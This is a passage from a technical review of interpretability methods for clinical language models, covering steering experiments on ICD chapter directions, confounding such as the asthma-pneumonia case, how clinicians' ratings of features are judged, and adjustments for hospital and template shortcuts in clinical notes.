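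The chapters were easy to decode from the models' activations. At the best layer, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven. However, the notes still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, which often names the disease. The features also worked nearly as well in the earliest layers as in later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues see this as a sign of a circuit that runs through the whole network. But early layers have combined little context, so the result also fits features that mainly respond to vocabulary. A classifier based on word counts would help decide between these explanations, but the team does not report one.

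They tested whether the features respond to more than disease names. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUROC and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. The table gives the range across the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the chapter alone | 1.3–2.9 |
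| Full notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences on geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

A full note has far more words that could activate a feature than a diagnosis name does, so the drop between them is less impressive than it looks. Notes from a neighbouring chapter are a fairer comparison because they are also long. The 10 in the top row is still a problem for this comparison, since the team says it holds by construction. If every feature fired on all notes from its own chapter and on 6% or fewer of those from the neighbouring chapter, each could separate the two chapters with an AUROC of about 0.97 or more. That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 for the best feature against all other chapters.

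Without refitting, the Qwen directions separated the chapters in a collection of patients' questions with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.82. This is better evidence because hospital templates alone could not produce the result, although shared medical vocabulary could.

### Steering towards the right chapter

For the causal test, the models read a discharge summary and chose its chapter from a list lettered A to Q. The team added the direction of the correct chapter to the hidden state of the last token before the answer. They tried every layer and several strengths, then measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed on the held-out notes. In the table, "pt" marks models that were only pretrained, and "it" marks models tuned to follow instructions.

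| Model | Layer steered | Probability before | Change | Change minus that from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B (Qwen family) | 24 | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
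| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The gains show that the later layers of the Qwen models can turn a chapter direction into the matching letter. The experimenters supplied the correct chapter, so the gains do not mean that the models became better at diagnosis. The change was small in the Gemma models, and the confidence interval includes zero for two of the 27B models.

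The last column can show a positive score for a direction that does nothing. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, random directions lowered the probability of the correct letter by 0.032, so a direction with no effect would score +0.032, almost the same as the published +0.033.

The team used four controls, one of which was random directions. Another was the direction that most directly raises the correct letter's score, added to check whether the gain came simply from pushing the model towards a letter. It did not reproduce the gain, and in Qwen3-8B-Base it was almost perpendicular to the chapter directions (cosine similarity 0.003). The other two controls were the direction of a wrong chapter and a direction built after shuffling the chapter labels among the notes. These two address the most important alternative explanation, that any push towards medical content would help, but the team gives no figures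 for either in the letter task.

The answer options may also have confused the models. From the seventh chapter on, the published prompt pairs chapter names with the wrong ICD ranges. For example, it lists 460–519, the range for respiratory disease, as circulatory disease. The number of notes in each chapter fits the names better than the ranges, so the labels may be correct.

The weak Gemma results may partly reflect the intervention strengths tested. The team tried the same strengths on every model, and all six Gemma models did best at the highest, 100. Hidden states can be much larger in Gemma than in other models. In a later experiment, the typical difference between chapters was 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base, so the same strength may have been too weak for Gemma. The near-zero changes are therefore poor evidence that Gemma models don't use the chapters.

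The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest steering was 0.283 at some layers and 0.022 at others, although the chapter was about equally readable at both. None of the five Qwen models responded best to steering at the layer where the chapter was most readable. A reviewer who picks a layer by probe accuracy and finds that steering has no effect there could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

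Even the clear Qwen results do not show whether the models use these directions when nobody adds them. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 triage cases in two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B. The medical features it tracked were active on the case description but inactive at the token just before a letter answer. Adding a chapter direction at that token may thus create a state that rarely occurs there naturally. Removing the direction from ordinary hidden states would be a more direct test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did find that subtracting multiples of the direction lowered the probability of the correct letter, but this pushes the hidden state the opposite way instead of only removing the direction from it.

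In at least one model, chapter information reaches the final token but has little influence on the answer. II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of notes, even though its hidden states just before the answer clearly separated the chapters. Adding the correct direction raised the probability of the right letter from 0.062 to 0.135.

The team also steered three models as they wrote free-text diagnoses, this time scaling the steering strength to each model. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 notes, while steering towards a wrong chapter did worse than steering in a random direction. In the model with the largest gain, 136 of 1,624 answers changed, for a net increase of 38 correct answers. The only Gemma model gained 1.2 correct diagnoses per 100 notes (p = 0.08).

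### Predicting which answers clinicians prefer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the activity of a chapter direction predicts which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, or as a specialist in another field. For each answer, the team averaged the projection onto the musculoskeletal direction over all tokens and subtracted the average for all 17 chapters. Before collecting ratings, they predicted that raters would prefer the answer with the higher value. An orthopaedic surgeon in training and a medical student then compared the answers to 38 questions without knowing which role the model had been given for each.

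Leaving out ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgements, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.13). It was right in 66% of judgements on the half of the pairs with the larger gaps in activity, but only about 45% on the other half. On the quarter with the largest gaps, it was right in 76% (38 of 50). Splitting the pairs by gap size was not in the published analysis plan. The p-values for these subsets are also too low, because they were calculated as if the judgements were independent, although both raters judged the same answers and each question supplied three pairs.

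The prediction was most accurate when one answer came from the model with no role and the other from the model playing the wrong specialist. Among the larger gaps in that group, it was right in 78% of judgements. The raters complained that some of the wrong specialist's answers dwelt on blood diseases or cancer. Such answers naturally contain less about bones and joints, so a count of orthopaedic terms might predict the raters' choices just as well.

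## What counts as matching medical knowledge

A reviewer may know what a feature responds to, and that the model uses it, without knowing whether it matches medical knowledge. Researchers often call such features "clinically meaningful", which can mean four things. The feature may have a medical name, such as "asthma". Its topic may be relevant to the task. It may push the prediction in the direction physicians expect. Or it may reflect a cause of the outcome, so that changing it would change what happens to the patient. The passages that activate a feature can support a name, but a reviewer needs medical judgement to assess relevance and an intervention on the model to test direction. Establishing a cause requires evidence about patients, which inspecting the model can't provide.

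### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others.

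This was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below average. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk, it would have taken away the treatment that made the risk low. With invented numbers, suppose that

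P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05 and P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20.

A model trained on the records learns the 5%, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the 20%.

The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. The researchers knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma data, but they were more worried about patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy protects against death.

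For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that adds up a separate curve for each item in the record:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + terms for some pairs of items.

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, and a physician can inspect each curve *f*. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 items, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, but no notes. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not recognised as problems. The team suspects that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

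An expert can repair this model by setting the asthma curve to zero. That would be harder with a model trained on clinical notes, because the model may spread the same information over features for asthma, inhalers and steroids.

Gehrmann and colleagues explain the asthma result differently. They say the hospital admitted asthmatics to intensive care even when their pneumonia was mild, so asthma became a sign of milder illness. Results from the 2015 model slightly support the treatment explanation, because asthma still lowered the predicted risk after adjusting for breathing rate, blood oxygen and other signs of severity. But the adjustment was incomplete, because normal or unmeasured values were often recorded as zero. On either explanation, the low risk depends on how hospitals handled asthmatics at the time.

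### Markers and causes

A feature can also have the expected direction without reflecting a cause. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse autoencoders in models that predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data were 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. They estimated how much each SAE feature changed the log odds of death, averaged over the notes in which it was active. A feature for palliative care, which aims at comfort more than cure, added 0.18, raising the odds by about 20%. A feature for walking independently subtracted 0.29, and one for acute kidney failure added 0.02. (The kidney feature comes from a different SAE, so its size is only roughly comparable.)

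Physicians would expect all three directions. Kidney failure can cause death, and treating it can prevent one. But doctors offer palliative care because they already expect the patient to die. The care does not cause the death, and withholding it would not save anyone.

The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose doctors had not tested their blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function. Doctors presumably skip the test when a patient looks healthy.

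| Effect on the predicted risk of death | Medical name | Relevant | Expected direction | Cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers it in pneumonia | Yes | Yes | No | No, the low risk reflects hospital practice |
| Palliative care raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a marker of expected death |
| Walking independently lowers it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly a marker of strength |
| Acute kidney failure raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
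| An unmeasured BUN lowers it | No | Yes | No clear expectation | No |

How strict a reviewer should be depends on the model's purpose. In slides on the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually receive, and for that purpose the model's lower risk estimate for asthmatics is correct. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

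### Codes, terminologies and guidelines

The easiest way to check whether a feature matches medical knowledge is to compare it with ICD codes, because hospitals already have them. However, Mullenbach and colleagues describe manual coding as error-prone. A coder may carry over a diagnosis from an earlier stay or add one because it increases the payment, so when a feature disagrees with the codes, the codes may be wrong.

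How well a feature matches a medical category depends partly on how broad the category is. The circulatory chapter of ICD-9, for example, includes both heart attacks and haemorrhoids, so a feature that matches the chapter could respond to either. With very specific codes, a feature that correctly detects heart failure will only partly match each of a dozen heart failure codes.

ICD codes can also misdescribe a feature because they mostly name problems. Mu and Chen had a language model write search terms for each diagnostic feature and choose a code from the search results, which prevents it from inventing codes. About half of the features received at least one code. One feature for "gait/mobility status" received R26.89 (other abnormalities of gait and mobility). But this feature lowered the predicted risk of death by about as much as the features for walking independently, so it probably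 responds to patients who walk well. ICD has many codes for trouble walking, but the search probably found none for walking normally.

Terminologies cover more of what clinicians write. SNOMED CT is a detailed vocabulary for health records, and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links terms from many such vocabularies to shared concepts. Software usually finds these concepts by comparing a note's wording with the entries. According to *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus*, this method recognises related forms of a term but misses different wordings of the same idea. For example, "EF 20 30" in a discharge summary means that the heart pumps out only 20–30% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. This is a sign of severe heart disease, but the phrase does not name a disease.

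The opposite error also occurs. When Gehrmann and colleagues used UMLS concepts to detect alcohol abuse, "Victim of abuse" ranked as more important than "Alcohol Abuse", perhaps because the software had linked the word "abuse" to the wrong concept. Even perfect matching would only identify the concept a phrase refers to. SNOMED CT can record that pneumonia affects the lungs, but not whether asthma should raise or lower a patient's predicted risk.

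Clinical guidelines are more useful for checking direction, because they list risk factors and warning signs. Caruana and colleagues checked their model this way against general medical knowledge. A BUN above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut, and the model's risk curve was low below 30 and high from 50 upwards. But they couldn't have looked up what a missing BUN means in a guideline, since guidelines are about patients and the model learned from records. Guidelines can also create misleading patterns. If hospitals follow a guideline that sends high-risk patients to intensive care, and the care works, the risk factor will look harmless in their data.

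### What clinicians' ratings measure

In Gehrmann and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred a convolutional network's phrases to dictionary concepts, but they were mainly judging relevance. They gave 300 ratings, about three for each of 50 phrases and 50 concepts. In the middle of the rating scale, a 2 meant a related item, such as a medication, and a 1 meant a looser association from clinical experience. The clinicians saw no context except the name of the condition. The ranking of phrases and concepts did not account for whether an item made the condition more or less likely, so the ratings could not test the direction of an association.

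The network's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.54-point gap between the average ratings is about five standard errors if all the ratings are independent, and still nearly three if the three ratings of each item count as a single rating.

A phrase can be relevant to a condition without showing that the patient has it. Under the study's strict definition of advanced heart disease, a history of heart failure or bypass surgery was not enough. Yet the network's most influential phrases for this condition included "coronary artery bypass graft" and "CHF with EF" (CHF is congestive heart failure). They also included "bifurcation aneurysm clipping", which usually refers to an operation on an artery in the brain. The clinicians especially liked some phrases in which "depression" appeared among other diseases, because they could tell that the phrase came from a list of diagnoses. Such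 a phrase makes the prediction easy to believe, but the network may only have detected a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down.

The clinicians' labels were more reliable for some conditions than others. When two people labelled the same notes, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.95 for depression but 0.71 for chronic neurological disease. When a network's output differs from the label, the label is therefore more likely to be wrong if the condition is chronic neurological disease than if it is depression.

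An earlier version of the study, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues' *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (2017), had the same phrase lists but no ratings. In that version, the team judged the network about as interpretable as the concept-based method. The journal version, which added the ratings, describes the network as more interpretable. The network's largest F1 gain over the concept-based models, which was for obesity, fell from 37 points out of 100 to 26 between the two versions because the best concept-based model improved from 60 to 71.

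Mullenbach and colleagues set a different standard by asking a physician whether a snippet adequately explained an ICD code. They conclude that their attention network finds meaningful explanations, noting that it had the most "highly informative" snippets. But it had only two more than the search that used just the code's description, a difference that could easily be chance. The search also chose passages that shared a word with the code but did not explain it. For systolic heart failure, it chose a passage reporting that the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal", which the physician did not mark as informative.

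Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked six certified medical coders and two people without medical coding experience to judge snippets for 3,813 predicted codes. The snippets came from either a transformer's attention scores or a simple linear model trained to imitate the transformer's predictions.

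| Source of the snippets | Informative, lay raters | Informative, certified coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 79.75% | 62.34% |
| Linear imitation | 57.25% | 9.36% |

The lay raters would have accepted more than half of the linear model's snippets, while the professionals rejected nine in ten. The two groups agreed on only 39% of the attention snippets that either group called highly informative. Part of the gap may come from the coders' work, which requires text that justifies a bill. For a tooth decay code, for example, both snippets mentioned dental extractions but not decay. A lay reader could reasonably consider them relevant, although dentists also pull teeth for other reasons.

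Physicians also disagree with one another. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, four hospital clinicians gave machine-written labels high average ratings, but in a tally covering three of them, only 16 of the 30 labels received at least 4 out of 5 from every rater. Some disagreements were about labels for supposedly protective features whose examples included patients with mixed clinical courses. The clinicians had also seen how strongly each feature was associated with death, which may have made labels that matched the direction of that association seem more convincing.

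### Language models as judges

Mu and Chen had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, decide whether each feature was related to death within 30 days. They ran it three times per feature, and all three runs agreed for 83–88% of the features (kappa 0.71–0.75). This agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that misreads an abbreviation may well do so in every run. Mu and Chen acknowledge that annotations by clinicians would be a stronger test.

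Bouchacourt and Brison had five medical experts and MedGemma predict from a feature's description whether the feature was active in a passage. The experts' averaged answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.44 for MedGemma. This gap doesn't show that experts are better judges, because they saw only features with high automated scores, and averaging their answers removed some of their individual errors. The task also tests only whether a description fits the feature, so a correct description of a template heading would score as well as one of a disease.

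Researchers can also compare features with experts' annotations instead of asking someone whether a feature's name sounds plausible. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used 167 clinical attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, that experts had marked in the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. For each attribute, it identified the best-matching feature and calculated its F1 score on held-out texts. SAE features matched the annotations far better than single neurons or random directions did. This method leaves less room for wishful interpretation, but it can only find what the experts chose to mark. It would miss a valid feature for a family's worries about going home, and it does not test direction or cause.

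A better comparison would give clinicians and a language model the same randomly chosen features, with some random directions mixed in. Both would first label whether each feature has a medical topic and whether that topic matters for the task. They would then predict whether the feature raises or lowers the risk, without seeing its measured effect. A single rating from 1 to 5 cannot separate these answers.

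### When a feature surprises a physician

A feature that contradicts medical knowledge may be an error, the result of a confounder (something else that affects the outcome and is linked to the feature), or a genuine finding. The curves in Caruana and colleagues' models include possible examples of all three.

The pneumonia model treated heart rates from 40 to 120 as equally risky, which would surprise a cardiologist, but the data contained no heart rates in that range. The records listed a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff either had not measured it or had considered it normal. Reading the raw records is enough to expose this kind of error.

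The model also predicted slightly lower risk for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect overfitting, because there were few such patients and the uncertainty was large. They also mention that some people may have inherited traits that help them survive into extreme old age. Retraining the model on other patients would help distinguish these explanations, since a chance pattern should disappear.

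Other patterns remain after retraining because they reflect real habits. Risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. The team suggests that retirement may have changed people's insurance and activity around 67, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump at 86 may also be an artefact. Caruana warns in the slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

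A second model, trained to predict readmission for 195,901 patients, had an equally odd curve for outpatient visits. A few recent visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. Comparing dialysis patients with each other would show whether the number of visits still helps predict readmission among them.

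Reviewers have reason to be suspicious when a model relies on an unfamiliar feature, since most such surprises have an ordinary explanation. But a reviewer who removes every unfamiliar feature will also remove any real discovery, and will keep wrong features that look familiar. For example, the network that read memory-clinic letters relied on mentions of a standard memory test but largely ignored the score.

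The most informative evidence comes from comparing hospitals that treat the same condition differently. If intensive care explains the asthma result, the effect should shrink or reverse in hospitals that treat asthmatics like everyone else, whereas it should persist there if asthma itself protects people from dying of pneumonia. These comparisons can still mislead because the hospitals' patients also differ. A randomised trial would settle the matter, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

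A feature can be a confounder for one purpose and a finding for another. Sending a pneumonia patient home because they have asthma is dangerous, but the pattern also suggests that fast, intensive treatment saves lives, which AAAS's abstract calls "great news for healthcare". To test this, researchers would need to compare similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment, including patients without asthma.

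## Hospital, template and writing style as shortcuts

In the pneumonia data, the hospitals' treatment decisions confounded the link between asthma and death. In a collection of clinical notes, a note's source can also be a confounder. A network usually receives no label for the hospital, ward or doctor behind a note, but each has its own headings, abbreviations and stock phrases. If one source's patients have the outcome more often, those phrases will predict it.

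### Confounding by provenance

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, describe the problem with a small causal diagram:

wording of the note ← source of the note → label.

The source of a clinical note, such as the hospital, can be a confounder, as age is in a study of kidney disease. Older people are more likely to have chronic kidney disease and more likely to die, so age explains part of the difference in death rates between people with and without the disease. Similarly, a note's wording and its label can be correlated only because both depend on the source.

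Relying on a note's source does no harm while each source keeps its old rate of the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term provenance shift for a change in that rate after training. In one of its examples, a model detects discussions about a patient's goals of care. Half of its training notes might come from palliative care specialists, who routinely have these discussions, and half from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists later start to screen every patient, a much smaller share of their notes will contain a discussion, but the model will still tend to predict one wherever the text reads like a specialist's.

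An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Developers train a model to detect heart failure on 1,000 notes from Hospital A and 1,000 from Hospital B. Hospital A runs a heart clinic, so 50% of its patients have heart failure, compared with 10% at Hospital B. Hospital A's template includes the line "Care plan reviewed with patient", which appears in 90% of its notes. Doctors at Hospital B type the same line in 10% of theirs. Within each hospital, the line is equally common in notes for patients with and without heart failure.

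For a phrase *w* that depends only on the source, Tan and colleagues' decomposition gives

P(disease | *w*) = P(disease | A) P(A | *w*) + P(disease | B) P(B | *w*).

Heart failure appears in 50% of notes from Hospital A and 10% of notes from Hospital B. Hospital A produces 90% of the notes with the line and 10% of the notes without it. The share with heart failure is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46 among notes with the line, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.14 among notes without it. When the heart clinic moves to Hospital B, the hospitals' rates swap, so the share falls to 0.14 among notes with the line and rises to 0.46 among notes without it.

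| | In training | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure at Hospital A | 50% | 10% |
| Heart failure at Hospital B | 10% | 50% |
| Heart failure in notes with the line | 46% | 14% |
| Heart failure in notes without the line | 14% | 46% |
| AUROC of the line alone | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The line still identifies the hospital just as reliably, but the hospital now implies the opposite about the patient. A reviewer could describe this feature correctly, confirm by ablation that the model uses it, and still not notice the problem. Splitting the training notes by hospital would reveal the problem, because the line has an AUROC of 0.5 within either hospital.

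### Adjusting for the source

Backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference, removes the source's influence by averaging over the possible sources:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*, A) P(A) + P(*y* | *x*, B) P(B).

For a note with the template line, this formula weights Hospital A by P(A) = 0.5, the share of all notes that come from that hospital, whereas the previous formula used P(A | *w*) = 0.9. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30 with or without the line, so the line no longer affects the prediction.

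Ding and colleagues applied this to 4,405 social history sections, 2,528 from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The task was to detect past or current drug abuse, which was recorded in 41.1% of the Washington sections and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. Ding and colleagues attributed the gap to sampling, which probably explains most of it, since the people who built the collection had deliberately selected most of the training notes to include more risk factors such as drug use.

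They trained a logistic regression on the text plus two extra inputs, one for each source, setting the input for the note's own source to 10 and the other to 0. The large value lets the regression account for the source with a very small weight, which regularisation barely penalises, so the weights on individual words absorb less of the difference between sources. To classify a new note, they calculated its probability once as if it came from Washington and once as if it came from MIMIC, then averaged the two, weighting each by that source's share of the training notes.

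They resampled the notes to imitate changing rates of drug abuse. The training sets had 2,000 notes, with drug abuse in 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes. In the test sets of 500 notes, the MIMIC rate ranged from zero to ten times the Washington rate, while the overall rate and the mix of sources stayed the same as in training. They ran each of the resulting 1,287 settings five times and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which rises when a model finds more of the positive notes with fewer false alarms.

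Adjustment helped when positive notes became more common in MIMIC, reversing the pattern in training. It raised AUPRC by 0.02–0.04 for a model that used lists of words, and by up to 0.04–0.06 for one that used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small transformer. When the shift went the other way, the unadjusted models were better by 0.01–0.02. This fits the two-hospital example. If heart failure rose to 60% at Hospital A and disappeared from Hospital B, the template line would predict it even better than in training, and a model that ignored the line would do worse. Developers who adjust for the source therefore lose a little accuracy if the old pattern grows stronger, but gain more if it reverses.

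Larger pretrained models still need adjustment. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with embeddings from Llama 2 and measured how steeply AUPRC fell as the rates shifted. A slope of 0 means the shift had no effect. With drug abuse in 72% of the notes, the slope was 0.013 for Llama 2, 0.016 for word lists and 0.028 for Sentence-BERT. Adjustment flattened the slope considerably for Sentence-BERT, from 0.035 to 0.005 in one setting, but made relatively little difference for Llama 2.

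These losses look mild, partly because a social history usually states whether a patient uses drugs. Death is much harder to predict from a note, so a model gains more from relying on the source. Tan and colleagues trained networks on data where the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio for testing. They report accuracy on the group of notes where a model does worst, such as positive notes from one source. After the reversal, this accuracy was 0.83 for drug abuse but 0.37 for death in MIMIC-III, well below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

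The most effective remedy tested was to discard notes until the outcome was equally common in both sources. This raised worst-group accuracy to 0.87 for drug abuse and 0.47 for death. Fifteen more elaborate training methods did no better on average, and most barely improved on ordinary training. The comparison did not include backdoor adjustment. Balancing the data does not guarantee a usable model, since an accuracy of 0.47 is still worse than a coin toss.

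A model's accuracy under the original rates poorly predicted its accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining 86–97% of the variation across three datasets. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model under simulated shifts before deployment. A hospital could then track how often the outcome occurs in each source and estimate how much accuracy the model has lost.

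### When the source is a person

A model can also learn shortcuts from notes within a single hospital. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, point out that hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. A model can then learn to recognise a caregiver's style instead of the condition. Balancing the data by caregiver would often leave too few notes, especially for rare conditions, so the team had a language model rewrite each note in the style of other caregivers. The diagnosis stays the same in every version, so style no longer predicts it.

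The rewriting can introduce errors. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitates this doctor may invent readings when it rewrites another patient's note. To prevent this, the team also used other information from the record, such as vital signs, and chose examples of the doctor's style from similar patients. They report better accuracy on data that differed from the training data than with standard methods for learning stable patterns. However, the approach depends on the record containing whatever else influenced what each doctor wrote.

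Adjusting for the source cannot remove a shortcut that exists within every source. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used only the MIMIC part of the social history collection and found that mentions of alcohol or smoking could lead large language models to report drug use in patients who had none. Comparing two hospitals would not reveal this error if their patients' habits and notes were similar.

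### Deleting templated and copied text

Developers can also delete the text that identifies the source. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023) lists repeated phrases such as "See flowsheet for further details", which contain no clinical terms but may well reveal which service wrote the note.

Cahoon and colleagues shortened Stanford charts with a tool called TRACE. It uses the record system's logs to find the templates and earlier notes used to write a note, then aligns their text with the note's. It removes the templated passages and keeps only the first copy of repeated text. Where no logs exist, as in MIMIC-III, it treats a sentence or paragraph as a template if it appears in the records of more than five patients. Two physicians checked samples of the removed text without knowing how it had been selected, and they attributed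 only 0.3–6.6% of the characters to the note's author.

Removing this text hardly changed the AUROC for predicting readmission, which went from 0.802 to 0.803 at Stanford and from 0.712 to 0.708 in MIMIC-III. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that shorter notes could also make models more robust at other hospitals, but they trained and tested each model on notes from the same hospital and left the comparison across sites to future work.

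The stable AUROC does not show whether the original models used templates as shortcuts. The models may not have used the templates, or the remaining text may identify the source just as well. TRACE removes only passages of at least 50 characters, partly to preserve short elements such as section headings. The line from the two-hospital example, "Care plan reviewed with patient", has 31 characters, so TRACE would keep it unless it was part of a longer block of template text.

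Repeated text can also contain medical information. A sentence copied for five days may describe a persistent problem, or one that nobody has rechecked. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) addresses this by separating repeated text from new text for models of ventilator treatment, where each decision depends on what has changed.

### Suppressing artefacts inside the network

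Mu and Chen's method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), removes artefacts from the model's hidden states without changing the notes. They tested it on the 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes described earlier, about 1,830 of which belong to patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

The first step was to train sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of two transformers already trained on MIMIC notes. ClinicalBERT accepts up to 512 tokens at a time and Clinical-Longformer up to 4,096. The training text was 120,000 notes from MIMIC-III and 80,000 from MIMIC-IV. Most of the autoencoders had 8,192 features, with 64 active per token.

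Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then labelled each feature three times, using the ten passages where the feature activated most strongly. Each run produced a description of the feature, one of seven categories, and a label for whether it was related to death. A feature went on the suppression list only if all three runs classified it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to death.

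The three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88–93% of cases. Most of that agreement probably concerns features that no run flagged. Only 44–51% of the features flagged by at least one run met the full rule. The rule therefore protects medical features well, but it may leave many real artefacts in place.

During fine-tuning, Mu and Chen froze the transformer up to the layer with the autoencoder and subtracted every listed feature from each token's hidden state:

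**x̃** = **x** − Σ *f*ⱼ**h**ⱼ, summed over the features *j* on the list.

Wu and colleagues applied this ablation to one feature at a time, but here the upper layers train on the altered states, so they learn to predict death without the listed features. The same features are also subtracted when the model runs on new notes.

The last step is an attribution for each feature, calculated after training. Let *s* be the predicted log odds of death and ∇ₜ*s* the list of rates at which *s* changes with each number in the hidden state of token *t*. The attribution of feature *j* is

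*A*ⱼ = Σₜ *f*ⱼ(*t*) (∇ₜ*s* · **h**ⱼ).

If a feature has an activation of 2 on a single token, and a small step in the feature's direction at that token raises *s* by 0.05 per unit, its attribution is 0.1. The formula approximates the effect of ablating the feature, but it covers all features at once, without a separate run for each. On 30 test notes, its ranking of the features nearly matched the ranking by exact ablation, with an average correlation of 0.976, but the sizes of the effects were off by about 38% on average.

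### Gains in accuracy and calibration

The table compares CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the identified artefacts from the text before fine-tuning. TopK and Matryoshka are the two autoencoder types described earlier.

| Network and layer | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
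| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

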